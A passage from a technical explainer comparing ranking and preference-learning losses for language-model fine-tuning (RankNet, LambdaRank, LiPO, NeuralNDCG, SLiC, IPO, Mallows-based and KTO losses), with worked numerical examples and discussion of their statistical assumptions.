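The most informative comparison is with a variant that keeps the likelihood but ranks programs by how many tests they pass, which forces an order on programs that pass different tests. One experiment used a version of FizzBuzz, an exercise in which a program prints one word for multiples of one number, another for multiples of a second, and both for multiples of both. Each of 60 inputs served as a test. On three versions of the task, the partial-order method reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program in all five runs, after about 100,000 sampled programs. Ranking by the number of passes took more samples on two versions, and on the third it did not reach 90% in two of the five runs.

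Counting how many inputs a program passes can hide an important failure. Yamashita and colleagues also trained a model by ordinary reinforcement learning on the version with multiples of 3 and 11, rewarding it for the share of inputs its programs passed. Partway through training, its programs passed 98% of the inputs on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33, the one input that is a multiple of both numbers.

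The evidence from real programming problems is weaker. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 44.7% of the problems when trained with partial orders and 42.0% when trained with rankings by pass rate. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67.9% and 67.4%, a difference well within the variation between three training runs.

The method still gives each program a single implicit reward, so the trained policy orders even programs that the tests leave unranked. Li and colleagues instead treat incomparability as a real feature of preferences. Their model gives each item several scores, and one item outranks another only if all its scores are higher. With a single score per item, the model reduces to Plackett–Luce.

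Partial orders also provide less to learn from. If each sampled program passes a test that all the others fail, no program outranks another. The likelihood is then 1 whatever the rewards are, so the loss is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

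## Using every pair in a list: LambdaRank

ListMLE treats a ranking as a series of choices. A developer can also treat it as a collection of pairs. The ranking A, B, C contains three results: A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. Adding up the logistic loss for every pair gives

loss = −(sum of log σ(r̂_i − r̂_j) over all pairs with i ranked above j)

In the running example, the loss starts at 3 · log 2 ≈ 2.079, and at the true reward gaps it is 0.313 + 0.127 + 0.313 = 0.753. With only two responses, the loss is the same as the DPO loss.

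Burges, Shaked and colleagues introduced this loss as RankNet in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005). They trained a neural network to rank web pages, using 17,004 search queries with up to 1,000 pages each. Microsoft's later retrospective, *RankNet*, describes the method as the first of three generations of ranking algorithms that the company built for web search.

RankNet assigns each pair a target probability of 1 for a clear win or 0.5 for a tie. The pairs don't have to cover the whole list or agree with each other. Burges and colleagues explicitly allow data in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. RankNet therefore makes an assumption about each pair but not about how a person produces a whole ranking.

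Developers of language models get the same loss when they split human rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A ranking of eight responses then adds 28 terms to the loss, while a single comparison adds one, so long lists can dominate training. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) avoids this by dividing the sum by the number of pairs.

The all-pairs loss pushes more symmetrically than ListMLE. When all implicit rewards are zero, it pushes A up and C down, each with weight 1. B gets no net push because it won one comparison and lost one, whereas ListMLE pushes it up slightly.

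### A product that is not a distribution

Jin and colleagues call the unweighted sum LambdaRank, although the original LambdaRank weights each pair. They derive it from the assumption that the probability of a whole ranking is the product of its pairwise probabilities:

P(1, 2, ..., m) = product of σ(r_i − r_j) over all pairs with i ranked above j

For A, B, C, this gives 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.471. But the products for the six possible rankings add up to only 0.873:

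| Outcome | Product | Product divided by 0.873 | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.471 | 0.539 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 0.173 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| B, A, C | 0.173 | 0.198 | 0.216 |
| B, C, A | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| C, A, B | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| Cycles | 0.127 | none | none |

The missing 0.127 is the probability that someone judging the three pairs independently would produce a cycle, which a ranking cannot contain.

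Dividing by 0.873 makes the probabilities add up to one, but the result is a different model. A now precedes B with probability 0.765, whereas a rater who sees only A and B prefers A with probability 0.731. The log-odds no longer add either. They are 1.18 for both A over B and B over C, which sum to 2.36, but the log-odds for A over C are 2.69. A developer who mixed pairs and longer lists in one data set would be fitting inconsistent models.

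The divisor also depends on the rewards, so the rescaled model's loss would need an extra term, the logarithm of the sum of the products. Jin and colleagues' formula omits this term, so their derivation does not establish that their loss is the negative log-likelihood of any distribution over rankings.

### Pairs as a composite likelihood

A sounder justification for the loss is *composite likelihood*, which adds up the log-probabilities of overlapping parts of the data as if they were independent. It doesn't require the product to be a distribution, only each term to be correct by itself. Under Plackett–Luce, each term is correct because every pair within a ranking follows Bradley–Terry. With enough rankings, the all-pairs loss is therefore lowest at the true reward gaps.

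*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) proves this in general. It calls the split into all pairs a *full breaking* and shows that the independent-pairs model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence has the true rewards, even though the pairs aren't independent.

Leaving pairs out can bias the fitted rewards. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) represents the choice of pairs as a graph over positions in the ranking, with a weight on each connection. If a developer keeps only neighbouring positions, first against second and second against third, the ranking A, C, B supplies no comparison of A with B, even though A ranked two places higher. With rankings that follow Plackett–Luce in the running example, the fitted gaps are 0.76 between A and B and 0.84 between B and C, instead of 1 and 1, and more data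 would not correct them.

The all-pairs loss can also be more robust than ListMLE. If a rater works from the bottom up, eliminating the worst response first, each pair in the ranking still follows Bradley–Terry with the true gap. The all-pairs loss therefore recovers a gap of 1 between A and B and 1 between B and C. ListMLE assumes that the rater worked from the top, so it estimates these gaps as about 1.00 and 0.90.

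### How much information the split loses

If Plackett–Luce does hold, ListMLE makes better use of the data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two methods mathematically. The comparison assumes that the reward is a linear function of d known features of a response, and that the data consist of n rankings of K responses each.

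For the estimator that splits rankings into pairs, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² · n))

leaving out a regularisation term. Here γ depends on the range of possible rewards and becomes very small when that range is wide. The error is measured in a norm that gives more weight to differences between responses that the data cover well. Both methods therefore approach the true rewards as n grows.

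Their bound for the full Plackett–Luce fit has an extra factor of K⁴ under the root, which makes it K² times larger than the bound for splitting, apart from a different γ. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference, which would otherwise favour splitting, to a loose proof. Their third theorem supports this explanation, because it shows that with many rankings the errors of both estimators are approximately normal around zero and the full fit has the smaller variance.

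In the running example, with a separate reward for each response, the theorem's formulas give a fairly small difference between the two variances. To match the precision of ListMLE, the all-pairs loss needs about 0.5% more rankings for the gap between A and B, 5% more for A and C, and 9% more for B and C. With eight equally good responses it needs 13% more, and this figure approaches one third as the number of equally good responses grows.

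In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) describe splitting as "inherently less efficient" because it ignores information within the ranking. They are right under Plackett–Luce, but a 5% or 13% loss of efficiency probably matters less than whether raters follow that model.

A bigger practical danger is overestimating the amount of data. The 28 pairs from one ranking of eight equally good responses are about as informative as nine independent comparisons. A developer who reports 280,000 pairs from 10,000 such rankings has the equivalent of roughly 93,000 independent comparisons.

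### What it costs to compute

The number of pairs grows quadratically with the length of the list, but the number of passes through the network only has to grow linearly. Each pair's loss depends on the network only through the two responses' rewards, so the program can calculate each response's reward once, add up the gradients from all of its pairs, and send the total back through the network.

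In *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006), Burges, Ragno and Le found that training RankNet this way was 5.1 times faster with a one-layer network and 8.0 times faster with a two-layer network. Running time had grown almost quadratically with the number of documents, with an exponent of 1.94. The change reduced the exponent to 1.19.

Language models allow the same reduction in computation. Processing 28 pairs separately means evaluating 56 responses under the policy, but only eight are different. The sigmoid calculations take almost no computation by comparison. ListMLE also needs eight evaluations, so the amount of computation is no reason to prefer either loss.

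Labelling can still take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues use a reward model that compares two responses at a time, and they acknowledge that the number of labels needed grows quadratically with the length of the list. A reward model that scores each response separately avoids this.

### Weighting pairs by a ranking metric

RankNet gives a mistake at the bottom of the list as much weight as one at the top. Burges, Ragno and Le explain why this is a problem for search. Suppose a query has ten results, two of them relevant, and the system ranks those two first and last. The top result is relevant, but eight pairs are in the wrong order. Moving the relevant results to second and third place reduces the number of wrong pairs to two, although the user now sees an irrelevant result first.

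Search engineers therefore evaluate rankings with metrics that emphasise the top. A common one is *discounted cumulative gain*, or DCG:

DCG = sum over all items of (2^label − 1) / log₂(1 + position)

The numerator is the *gain*, which rises with the item's graded label. The denominator is the *discount*, which is 1 in first place, 1.585 in second and 2 in third. NDCG, the normalised version, divides DCG by the highest DCG possible for that list.

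Let A, B and C have labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01. Their gains are 0.986, 0.414 and 0.007. The correct order has a DCG of 1.251, and swapping A and B lowers it to 1.040.

Gradient descent can't optimise DCG directly. A small change in the rewards usually doesn't change the order, so DCG stays the same and its gradient is zero. When two items swap places, DCG jumps and its gradient is undefined.

LambdaRank gets around this by specifying the gradients without first writing down a loss. At each training step, it sorts the items by their current rewards. For every pair with different labels, it calculates how much the metric would change if those two items swapped places and all the others stayed where they were. It then multiplies RankNet's push on that pair by the size of the change:

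push = Δ(i, j) · σ(r̂_j − r̂_i)

where i is the item with the higher label. Item i receives this push upwards and item j receives it downwards. For DCG, the change is the difference in gains times the difference in inverse discounts:

Δ(i, j) = |G_i − G_j| · |1/D_i − 1/D_j|

where G is the gain and D the discount at the item's current position. For A and B in the correct order, that is 0.572 × 0.369 = 0.211, the same as the drop from 1.251 to 1.040.

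Burges, Ragno and Le chose this rule by experiment rather than deriving it from a model of human choice. They tried ten ways of setting the pushes on web-search data, including one that treated documents as if springs connected them, and kept the one that worked best on a validation set.

Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes a test of whether LambdaRank finds a maximum of NDCG. The researcher shifts a trained model's weights slightly in random directions. If NDCG falls for all of 459 directions, the researcher can be 99% confident that no more than 1% of directions would improve it. Burges reports that LambdaRank does optimise NDCG, based on this kind of evidence. LambdaRank also works for other metrics if the developer replaces the change in NDCG with the change in the chosen metric.

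### Is there a loss behind the gradients?

A set of pushes is not always the gradient of a function. Burges, Ragno and Le show that for it to be one, the effect of item j's reward on the push for item i must equal the effect of item i's reward on the push for item j. LambdaRank satisfies this condition while the order stays fixed, because its weights are constant and the pushes come from a weighted sum of logistic losses. The difficulty arises when two items change places and the weights jump.

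Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, set out to supply the missing loss. They treat the current ranking π as a hidden variable, so that the probability of the labels y given the scores s is

P(y | s) = sum over all rankings π of P(y | s, π) · P(π | s)

For the first factor, they raise the Bradley–Terry probability of each pair to the power Δ(i, j). Taking the logarithm turns the exponent into LambdaRank's weight. For the second factor, they put all the probability on the ranking produced by sorting the scores.

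Training then alternates between two steps, following the expectation–maximisation algorithm. The first sorts the items and fixes the weights, and the second improves the model while holding those weights constant. Wang and colleagues conclude that LambdaRank has a well-defined loss and that the procedure converges to a local minimum.

The framework is useful for designing losses, but it does not give LambdaRank a ranking assumption in the usual sense, because a Bradley–Terry probability raised to a power is no longer the probability of a verdict. If two responses have equal rewards and the exponent is one half, "A beats B" and "B beats A" each get 0.707, and the two values add up to 1.414 instead of 1. "Weighted composite likelihood" is a more accurate description of the loss, with weights that reflect which mistakes a developer cares about.

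The convergence argument is also weaker than it looks, because the weights change whenever the order does, so the loss can rise even when the ranking improves. Suppose A, B and C have labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01. A's implicit reward is 1 higher than those of B and C, which are almost equal, with C just ahead of B. The loss is then 0.240. If a tiny training step moves B ahead of C, the order becomes correct, but the loss rises to 0.256. This happens because C drops to third place, which increases the weight on the pair of A and C, the pair with the largest difference in labels.

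Wang and colleagues also show that LambdaRank's loss bounds a coarser metric than the one their own new losses are based on. Many applications use a truncated metric that counts only the top K places. Jagerman, Qin and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Optimizing Top-K Metrics for Neural Ranking Models* that the LambdaLoss paper could handle this case only with an unsound heuristic, and they derive replacements for that heuristic.

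### The version for language models

*LiPO* brings LambdaRank to preference learning by using implicit rewards as the scores. Its main loss is

loss = sum over pairs with label_i > label_j of Δ(i, j) · log(1 + exp(−(r̂_i − r̂_j)))

with the same gains and discounts as before. Only reward gaps appear in the logistic term, and adding a constant to every reward leaves the sorted order unchanged. The unknown term β · log Z(x) therefore cancels here too.

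These weights give the loss something that ListMLE lacks, sensitivity to the size of the differences in quality. If the policy currently ranks each list correctly, the weights for the two lists of labels that ListMLE treats alike are:

| Pair | Labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.211 | 0.0036 | 58 |
| First and third | 0.490 | 0.0098 | 50 |
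| Second and third | 0.053 | 0.0013 | 42 |

The list with nearly equal labels has weights 42 to 58 times smaller, so it has little effect on a batch that also contains lists with clear differences. This seems sensible when the labels come from a noisy reward model, since a difference of 0.01 may well be due to chance.

LiPO's formula uses DCG rather than NDCG. The original LambdaRank divides by each list's best possible DCG, which would reduce the ratios to between 30 and 41 because the second list's best DCG is lower.

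The weights also change with the policy. If the policy ranks the first list in reverse, as C, B, A, the weight on B and C rises from 0.053 to 0.150 and the weight on A and B falls from 0.211 to 0.075. The discount always reduces differences most at the bottom of the policy's current order, not the labelled order.

### What the labels have to mean

This loss needs graded labels with meaningful distances between them, and a developer has to choose how to produce them. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to compare every pair of responses, then label each response with its average probability of winning, counting a comparison with itself as one half. In the running example, the true pairwise probabilities would give labels of 0.704 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.296 for C.

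Such a label depends on the other responses in the list. If we replace C with D, whose reward is 1.9, A's label drops from 0.704 to 0.585 even though A's text is unchanged. The labels are meaningful within a list but don't measure quality on a fixed scale across prompts.

When people supply only a ranking, Liu and colleagues set every winning probability to 1 or 0, so three ranked responses always get labels of 0.833, 0.500 and 0.167. Three responses that differ greatly in quality therefore get the same labels as three that are nearly equal. The weights still depend on position, but the advantage over ListMLE shown in the table disappears.

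Haldar and colleagues take their weights from the observed ranking instead of graded labels. Their loss also pairs each response with every lower-ranked one, though it isn't logistic, and it gives more weight to pairs further apart in the ranking. For three responses, the weights are 0.22 for the first and second, 0.44 for the first and third, and 0.33 for the second and third. Unlike LambdaRank's weights, these don't favour the top of the ranking, since the bottom two responses get more weight as a pair than the top two.

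The numerical scale of the labels also matters, because the gain is exponential. In web search, labels typically run from 0 to 4, which gives gains of 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15, so the difference between the top two grades is eight times the difference between the bottom two. On LiPO's scale from 0 to 1, a step of 0.1 at the top adds less than twice as much gain as the same step at the bottom. Human preferences don't determine which scale is right, but multiplying the labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 by four would raise the ratio of the upper gain difference to the lower one from 1.4 to 3.9.

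If labels vary between raters, the weights also change which rewards minimize the loss. Suppose 731 of 1,000 raters prefer A to B, and the ones who prefer A see a difference in gain four times as large as the ones who prefer B. For a list of these two items, the unweighted loss is lowest when A's reward is 1 higher than B's, while the weighted loss is lowest when the gap is 1 + log 4 ≈ 2.39. The weighted gap reflects how much better people think A is as well as how many of them think so. Many developers might want that, but the gap no longer predicts the share of raters who prefer A.

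The logarithmic discount is borrowed from search. It assumes that the top of the list matters most, which is reasonable when people scan results from top to bottom. But a chatbot user usually sees one response, sampled from the model, and never sees the training list. Positions in that list come from implicit rewards, so the response in first place may not be the one the policy is most likely to write.

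A developer who only cares about the best response could use a metric that counts only first place. Each pair that includes the response the policy currently ranks first would then have a weight equal to the difference in gain between its two responses, and all other pairs would have a weight of zero.

### Optimising the metric itself

Researchers can also replace DCG with a smooth approximation and differentiate that, instead of weighting pairs. An early method, SoftRank, adds normal noise to the scores and maximises the expected NDCG. Wang and colleagues argue that the resulting objective is smooth but not convex, so training easily gets stuck at a local optimum. Most methods of this kind have the same drawback.

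ApproxNDCG smooths the position. An item's position is 1 plus the number of items ahead of it, so the method replaces "ahead" with a sigmoid:

position of i ≈ 1 + sum over j ≠ i of σ(α · (r̂_j − r̂_i))

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and α = 1, the approximate positions are 1.39, 2.00 and 2.61. Zhao and colleagues use α = 25, which makes the positions almost exactly 1, 2 and 3.

The drawback of this greater accuracy is that a pair with a large reward gap has almost no gradient, even when it is in the wrong order, because a sigmoid is flat at both ends. With α = 25, a wrong gap of 0.4 already puts the sigmoid within 0.00005 of its limit. Under the logistic loss, the gradient instead grows towards its maximum as the mistake gets worse. In language-model training, all implicit rewards start at zero, so every gap starts where the sigmoid is steepest and the problem mainly affects pairs that go wrong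 later.

NeuralNDCG, which Zhao and colleagues use for their main method, smooths the sorting operation. It builds a table with a row for each position and a column for each response, and each entry is the estimated share of that response in that position. For n responses, row i is the softmax of

((n + 1 − 2i) · r̂_j − sum over k of |r̂_j − r̂_k|) / τ

over the responses j. The temperature τ controls how sharp the shares are. With τ = 1, the running example gives:

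| Position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 |
| Second | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| Third | 0.013 | 0.265 | 0.721 |

Each position's gain is then the average of the responses' gains, weighted by that row. Each row adds up to one, but B's column adds up to 1.107 and A's and C's to 0.947 each, so the estimate would count B's gain too heavily. Zhao and colleagues correct this by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns until they all add up to one.

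*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) avoids the correction by sorting with a fixed sequence of comparisons between neighbours. Each comparison in ordinary sorting puts the larger number first, but here it mixes the two numbers, so 1 and 2 might become 1.94 and 1.06. Every step preserves the total share of each response and each position. In this version, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the list length, which is not a problem for the short lists used in preference learning.

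Zhou and colleagues also replace the log-ratio with a length-averaged log-probability plus terms that depend on rank. Comparing their complete method with DPO therefore measures the combined effect of changing the reward definition and the ranking loss.

Zhou and colleagues argue for optimising NDCG on the grounds that developers judge models by win rates, whereas existing losses optimise something else. This mismatch is real, but they don't show that NDCG removes it. NDCG measures how well the policy orders a fixed list, which isn't a win rate either, and they note that nobody had explored how the two are related.

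These surrogates also don't estimate a hidden reward from human choices. They use only the policy's implicit rewards and the labels, and they train the policy to put responses in the right order rather than to produce reward gaps that predict how people vote. When labels vary, the order with the highest expected DCG sorts responses by their average gain, which can differ from their average label. Suppose half the raters label one response 1 and the other half label it 0, while everyone labels another response 0.5. The average labels are equal, but the average gains are 0.5 and 0.414, so expected DCG is higher when the response that divides raters comes first.

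## Losses that replace the logistic choice rule

LambdaRank changes the weight of each pair but keeps the logistic loss. Other methods replace that loss. Some do not assign a probability to the rater's verdict, and others assume a different model of how raters reach verdicts.

### A margin instead of a probability

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained summarisation models on pairs in which a rater preferred A to B, using

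loss = max(0, δ − log π_θ(A) + log π_θ(B)) − λ · log π_θ(y_ref)

The first term is a *hinge loss*, which is zero once A's log-probability exceeds B's by a margin δ, set to 1 in the paper. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on a target text y_ref, either a human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples. This term keeps the policy near its starting point without a second copy of the model in memory.

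Below the margin, every pair pushes A up and B down at full strength. Above it, the push stops, which already prevents a unanimous label from driving the two responses apart indefinitely.

The hinge term is not the negative log-likelihood of a choice. If it were, exponentiating its negative would give the probability of each verdict, and the two probabilities would sum to 1. Instead, the two values sum to 0.736 at a gap of 0, where each is 0.368, and to 1.135 at a gap of 1.

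Because the loss doesn't model a probability, the learned reward gap doesn't reflect the size of the majority. Suppose 731 of 1,000 raters prefer A to B. While A's reward exceeds B's by less than the margin δ, the 731 labels for A outweigh the 269 for B, and training widens the gap. Once the gap exceeds δ, only the labels for B still affect it, so training narrows it. The gap settles at exactly δ, as it would if 510 or 990 raters preferred A. The loss also can't represent cyclic preferences, because it still gives each response a single score.

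The score here is the plain log-probability, which puts long responses at a disadvantage. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on the human-labelled pairs, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer. They suspect the data was the cause, because other models had written the summaries in those pairs. Training converged reliably when they sampled eight summaries per document from the fine-tuned starting model and ranked them in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons and yields seven training pairs. The margin may also have contributed to the growing length, because long preferred summaries take longest to reach it and so affect training for longest. SimPO without its division by length has a similar problem.

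### When every label agrees

Under Bradley–Terry, if response A always beats response B, A's reward must be infinitely higher. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy then gives B zero probability, whatever the value of β, the coefficient meant to keep the policy near the reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's ratio of A's probability to B's by exp((r_A − r_B) / β), so an infinite reward gap makes the ratio infinite.

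This can happen even when raters as a whole disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen raters all pick A about half the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. By the same argument, the probability of a response that loses all its comparisons goes to zero. Such responses are common in large data sets, where many responses appear only once or twice.

Training a separate reward model has the same problem in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits and keeps the gaps between its rewards finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise argues that removing the learned reward removes a source of regularisation. Stopping DPO early can partly compensate for the lost regularisation.

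Their remedy starts from a more general objective. The policy π should maximise

E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from π, y′ comes from a fixed policy μ that supplied the responses for comparison, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ(q) is the log-odds log(q / (1 − q)) and Bradley–Terry holds, the first term is the expected reward minus a constant, so this is the usual objective. But log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.6% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 73%.

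*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q, so the reward of a response is its win rate against responses drawn from μ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so two rewards can differ by at most 1, and the optimal policy can't multiply the reference policy's probability ratio of A to B by more than exp(1/β). *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same reward, except that the responses used for comparison are drawn from the reference policy.

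### The squared loss

For IPO's optimal policy, the implicit reward gap between A and B equals the difference between their win rates. Nobody knows the win rates, but Azar and colleagues prove that single votes can stand in for them. A vote for A sets a target of 1 for the gap r̂_A − r̂_B. Read the other way round, the same vote sets a target of 0 for r̂_B − r̂_A. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from a constant,

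loss = (r̂_A − r̂_B − 1/2)²

Papers usually give this loss without β in the log-ratios and with a target of 1/(2β), which only rescales it. With β included, every labelled pair has a target of one half, and the loss rises again when the gap exceeds it.

If a developer collects many labels for one pair, the gap that minimises each loss depends on the share of votes for A:

| Votes for A | Hinge, δ = 1 | DPO | IPO |
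|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 73.1% | 1 | 1 | 0.231 |
| 99% | 1 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1 or more | no limit | 0.5 |

The hinge column measures gaps in plain log-probability, the others in implicit reward. IPO's gap is simply the share of votes minus one half.

With IPO, β again limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. If there are two responses, the reference policy is uniform and every vote favors A, IPO's policy chooses A with probability 0.562 when β is 2, 0.731 when β is 0.5 and 0.993 when β is 0.1. DPO's policy chooses A with probability 1 in every case.

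A fixed target also has a drawback. Suppose the data contain one label for each of three pairs: A over B, B over C and A over C. The gaps can't all be one half, because the first two must add up to the third. The best fit is 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The gap between A and C then exceeds its target, so training pushes those two responses together, although they are the furthest apart in quality. When Azar and colleagues trained on this data set in a small experiment, DPO put all the probability on A at every β they tried, but IPO did not when β was large.

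The target can also be too small to put a pair in the right order. Chen and colleagues, who measured ranking accuracy, prove that a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still prefer the worse response if the reference policy's log-ratio of the better response to the worse is below −1/(2β). With β = 0.1, IPO's target raises the log-ratio by 5, so a pair that starts at −12 ends at −7, where the policy still favours the worse response by about 1,100 to 1. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss, like DPO's, controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities.

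### What IPO assumes instead

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls IPO "preference model free" because its derivation never uses Bradley–Terry. Without that assumption, IPO's pairwise probabilities can take any values, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that they can even be non-transitive.

In exchange, a response's reward depends on the responses it is compared with, as its label does in *LiPO*. The proof that votes can stand in for win rates also requires both responses in a pair to be independent draws from μ. A data set that keeps only the best and worst of several samples doesn't meet this condition. When IPO is trained on fresh comparisons from the current policy, the opponents improve along with the policy. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained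 Preference Learning* (2025), this amounts to using self-play to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no other policy beats on average.

The results of IPO and DPO are closer than their derivations suggest. If developers sample pairs independently from μ and collect many labels for each, then at the minimum of the DPO loss, each response's predicted win rate against μ equals its actual win rate, even if Bradley–Terry is false. The predicted win rate rises with the fitted reward, so DPO's rewards put the responses in the same order as IPO's, but with different spacing. In the running example with β = 0.5, IPO's policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.475, 0.316 and 0.210, while DPO's gives them 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Lowering IPO's β to 0.102 would make the two policies identical, so comparing the methods at the same β is unfair.

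This makes an example with four responses in Azar and colleagues puzzling. The first response beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. They report that at β = 0.1, the policy trained with IPO chose the fourth response and the one trained with DPO chose the first. They attribute this to the lopsided 99%. But the average win rates are, in order, 0.498, 0.378, 0.438 and 0.688. With evenly sampled pairs, enough labels and complete training, DPO would also choose the fourth, so the difference probably came from the sample or the optimisation.

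### Distance from a central order

Tang and Feng published ranked choice preference optimisation in October 2025. It turns a model of how people choose into a loss by inserting the implicit rewards and taking the negative log-likelihood. Multinomial logit, for example, gives the contrastive loss.

The choice model has to meet two conditions. First, the rewards alone must determine the choice probabilities. This excludes cases such as a poem whose impressions vary more than those of other responses, or a second soup that takes customers mainly from the first. Second, the likelihood must be tractable, meaning that the data determine the rewards, apart from a shift or a change of scale, and that the likelihood has simple gradients.

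Their main alternative to logit is a *Mallows model*. It assumes a central order of the responses and gives each possible ranking a probability proportional to φ^d, where d is the ranking's distance from the central order and φ lies between 0 and 1. Almost everyone reports the central order when φ is near 0, and all rankings are about equally likely when φ is near 1.

The best known distance, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs in the wrong order. Tang and Feng use the *reverse major index*, which looks only at neighbours in the ranking. In a ranking of m responses, it adds m − i whenever the response in position i is worse than the next one. They chose it because it gives short formulas for choices from any set, whereas most Mallows models require a sum over all possible rankings. With φ = 0.368, the running example gives:

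| Ranking | Plackett–Luce | Mallows, Kendall's tau | Mallows, reverse major index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.179 | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.066 | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

In the last column, a rater who wrongly puts B first is then 2.7 times as likely to put A last as to put it second. It is hard to believe that real people rank this way, and the main reason to accept the assumption seems to be that its formula is convenient.

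For a single pair, the model assumes that the better response wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), here 0.731, however large the difference in quality. A therefore beats B and C equally often, whereas Bradley–Terry gives A a probability of 0.881 against C. Tang and Feng regard this reliance on order alone as a form of robustness, but it still assumes that raters are as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a close one.

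### A bounded loss and a wrong label

The negative log-likelihood of a Mallows pair is −log φ higher when the policy ranks the pair wrongly than when it ranks it correctly. This is a step function with no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace the step with a sigmoid:

loss = −log φ(x) · σ(r̂_B − r̂_A)

when the rater preferred A. The smoothing means that the loss is no longer an exact likelihood. For a best-of-several choice, the loss adds up one such sigmoid for each losing response. For a top-k ranking, it compares each ranked response with the next, giving more weight to the top positions, and compares the last ranked response with everything left over.

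The factor −log φ(x) should be large when raters agree about a prompt. Tang and Feng estimate it from the model's uncertainty about each next token, giving less weight to prompts where the model is less certain. This uncertainty is only a rough substitute for disagreement among raters, because a model can be unsure how to word an answer even when every rater would agree on which of two answers is better.

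The sigmoid never exceeds 1, whereas DPO's loss grows without limit as a pair gets worse. The difference shows most clearly in the gradients. The table gives the strength with which each loss pushes the labelled winner up relative to the labelled loser, leaving out constant factors:

| Winner's current reward minus loser's | Hinge, δ = 1 | DPO | IPO | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.993 | 11 | 0.007 |
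| −1 | 1 | 0.731 | 3 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 | −9 | 0.007 |

In the first row, the policy has learned from other data that one response is far better than another, with a gap of 5, but a careless rater picks the worse one. DPO pushes against what the policy has learned at almost full strength, and IPO pushes even harder. The bounded loss pushes about 150 times more weakly than DPO.

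The bounded loss gives almost no weight to a label that strongly contradicts the policy's implicit rewards, whether the label is wrong or correct. It also offers little protection against wrong labels at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero and wrong labels affect the policy as much as correct ones.

A bounded loss does not solve the problem of infinite gaps either. If 731 of 1,000 raters prefer A, the average loss, leaving out −log φ, falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 towards 0.269 as the gap grows, and it never reaches a minimum. The same happens with any majority, even 510 votes out of 1,000, whereas DPO has no finite minimum only when the votes are unanimous. In practice, the gradient becomes so small that the gap eventually stops growing, and its final size depends on the length of training and the learning rate.

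### Judging one response at a time

All of these losses need at least two responses to the same prompt. Many products collect only a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down on a single response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such data, based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people evaluate gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. They become less sensitive further away from that point, and a loss affects them more than an equal gain. The original curve is a power function, which is numerically unstable in training, so KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) uses a sigmoid:

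- for a desirable response, loss = λ_D · (1 − σ(r̂ − β · z))
- for an undesirable response, loss = λ_U · (1 − σ(β · z − r̂))

The reference point z is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy on that prompt.

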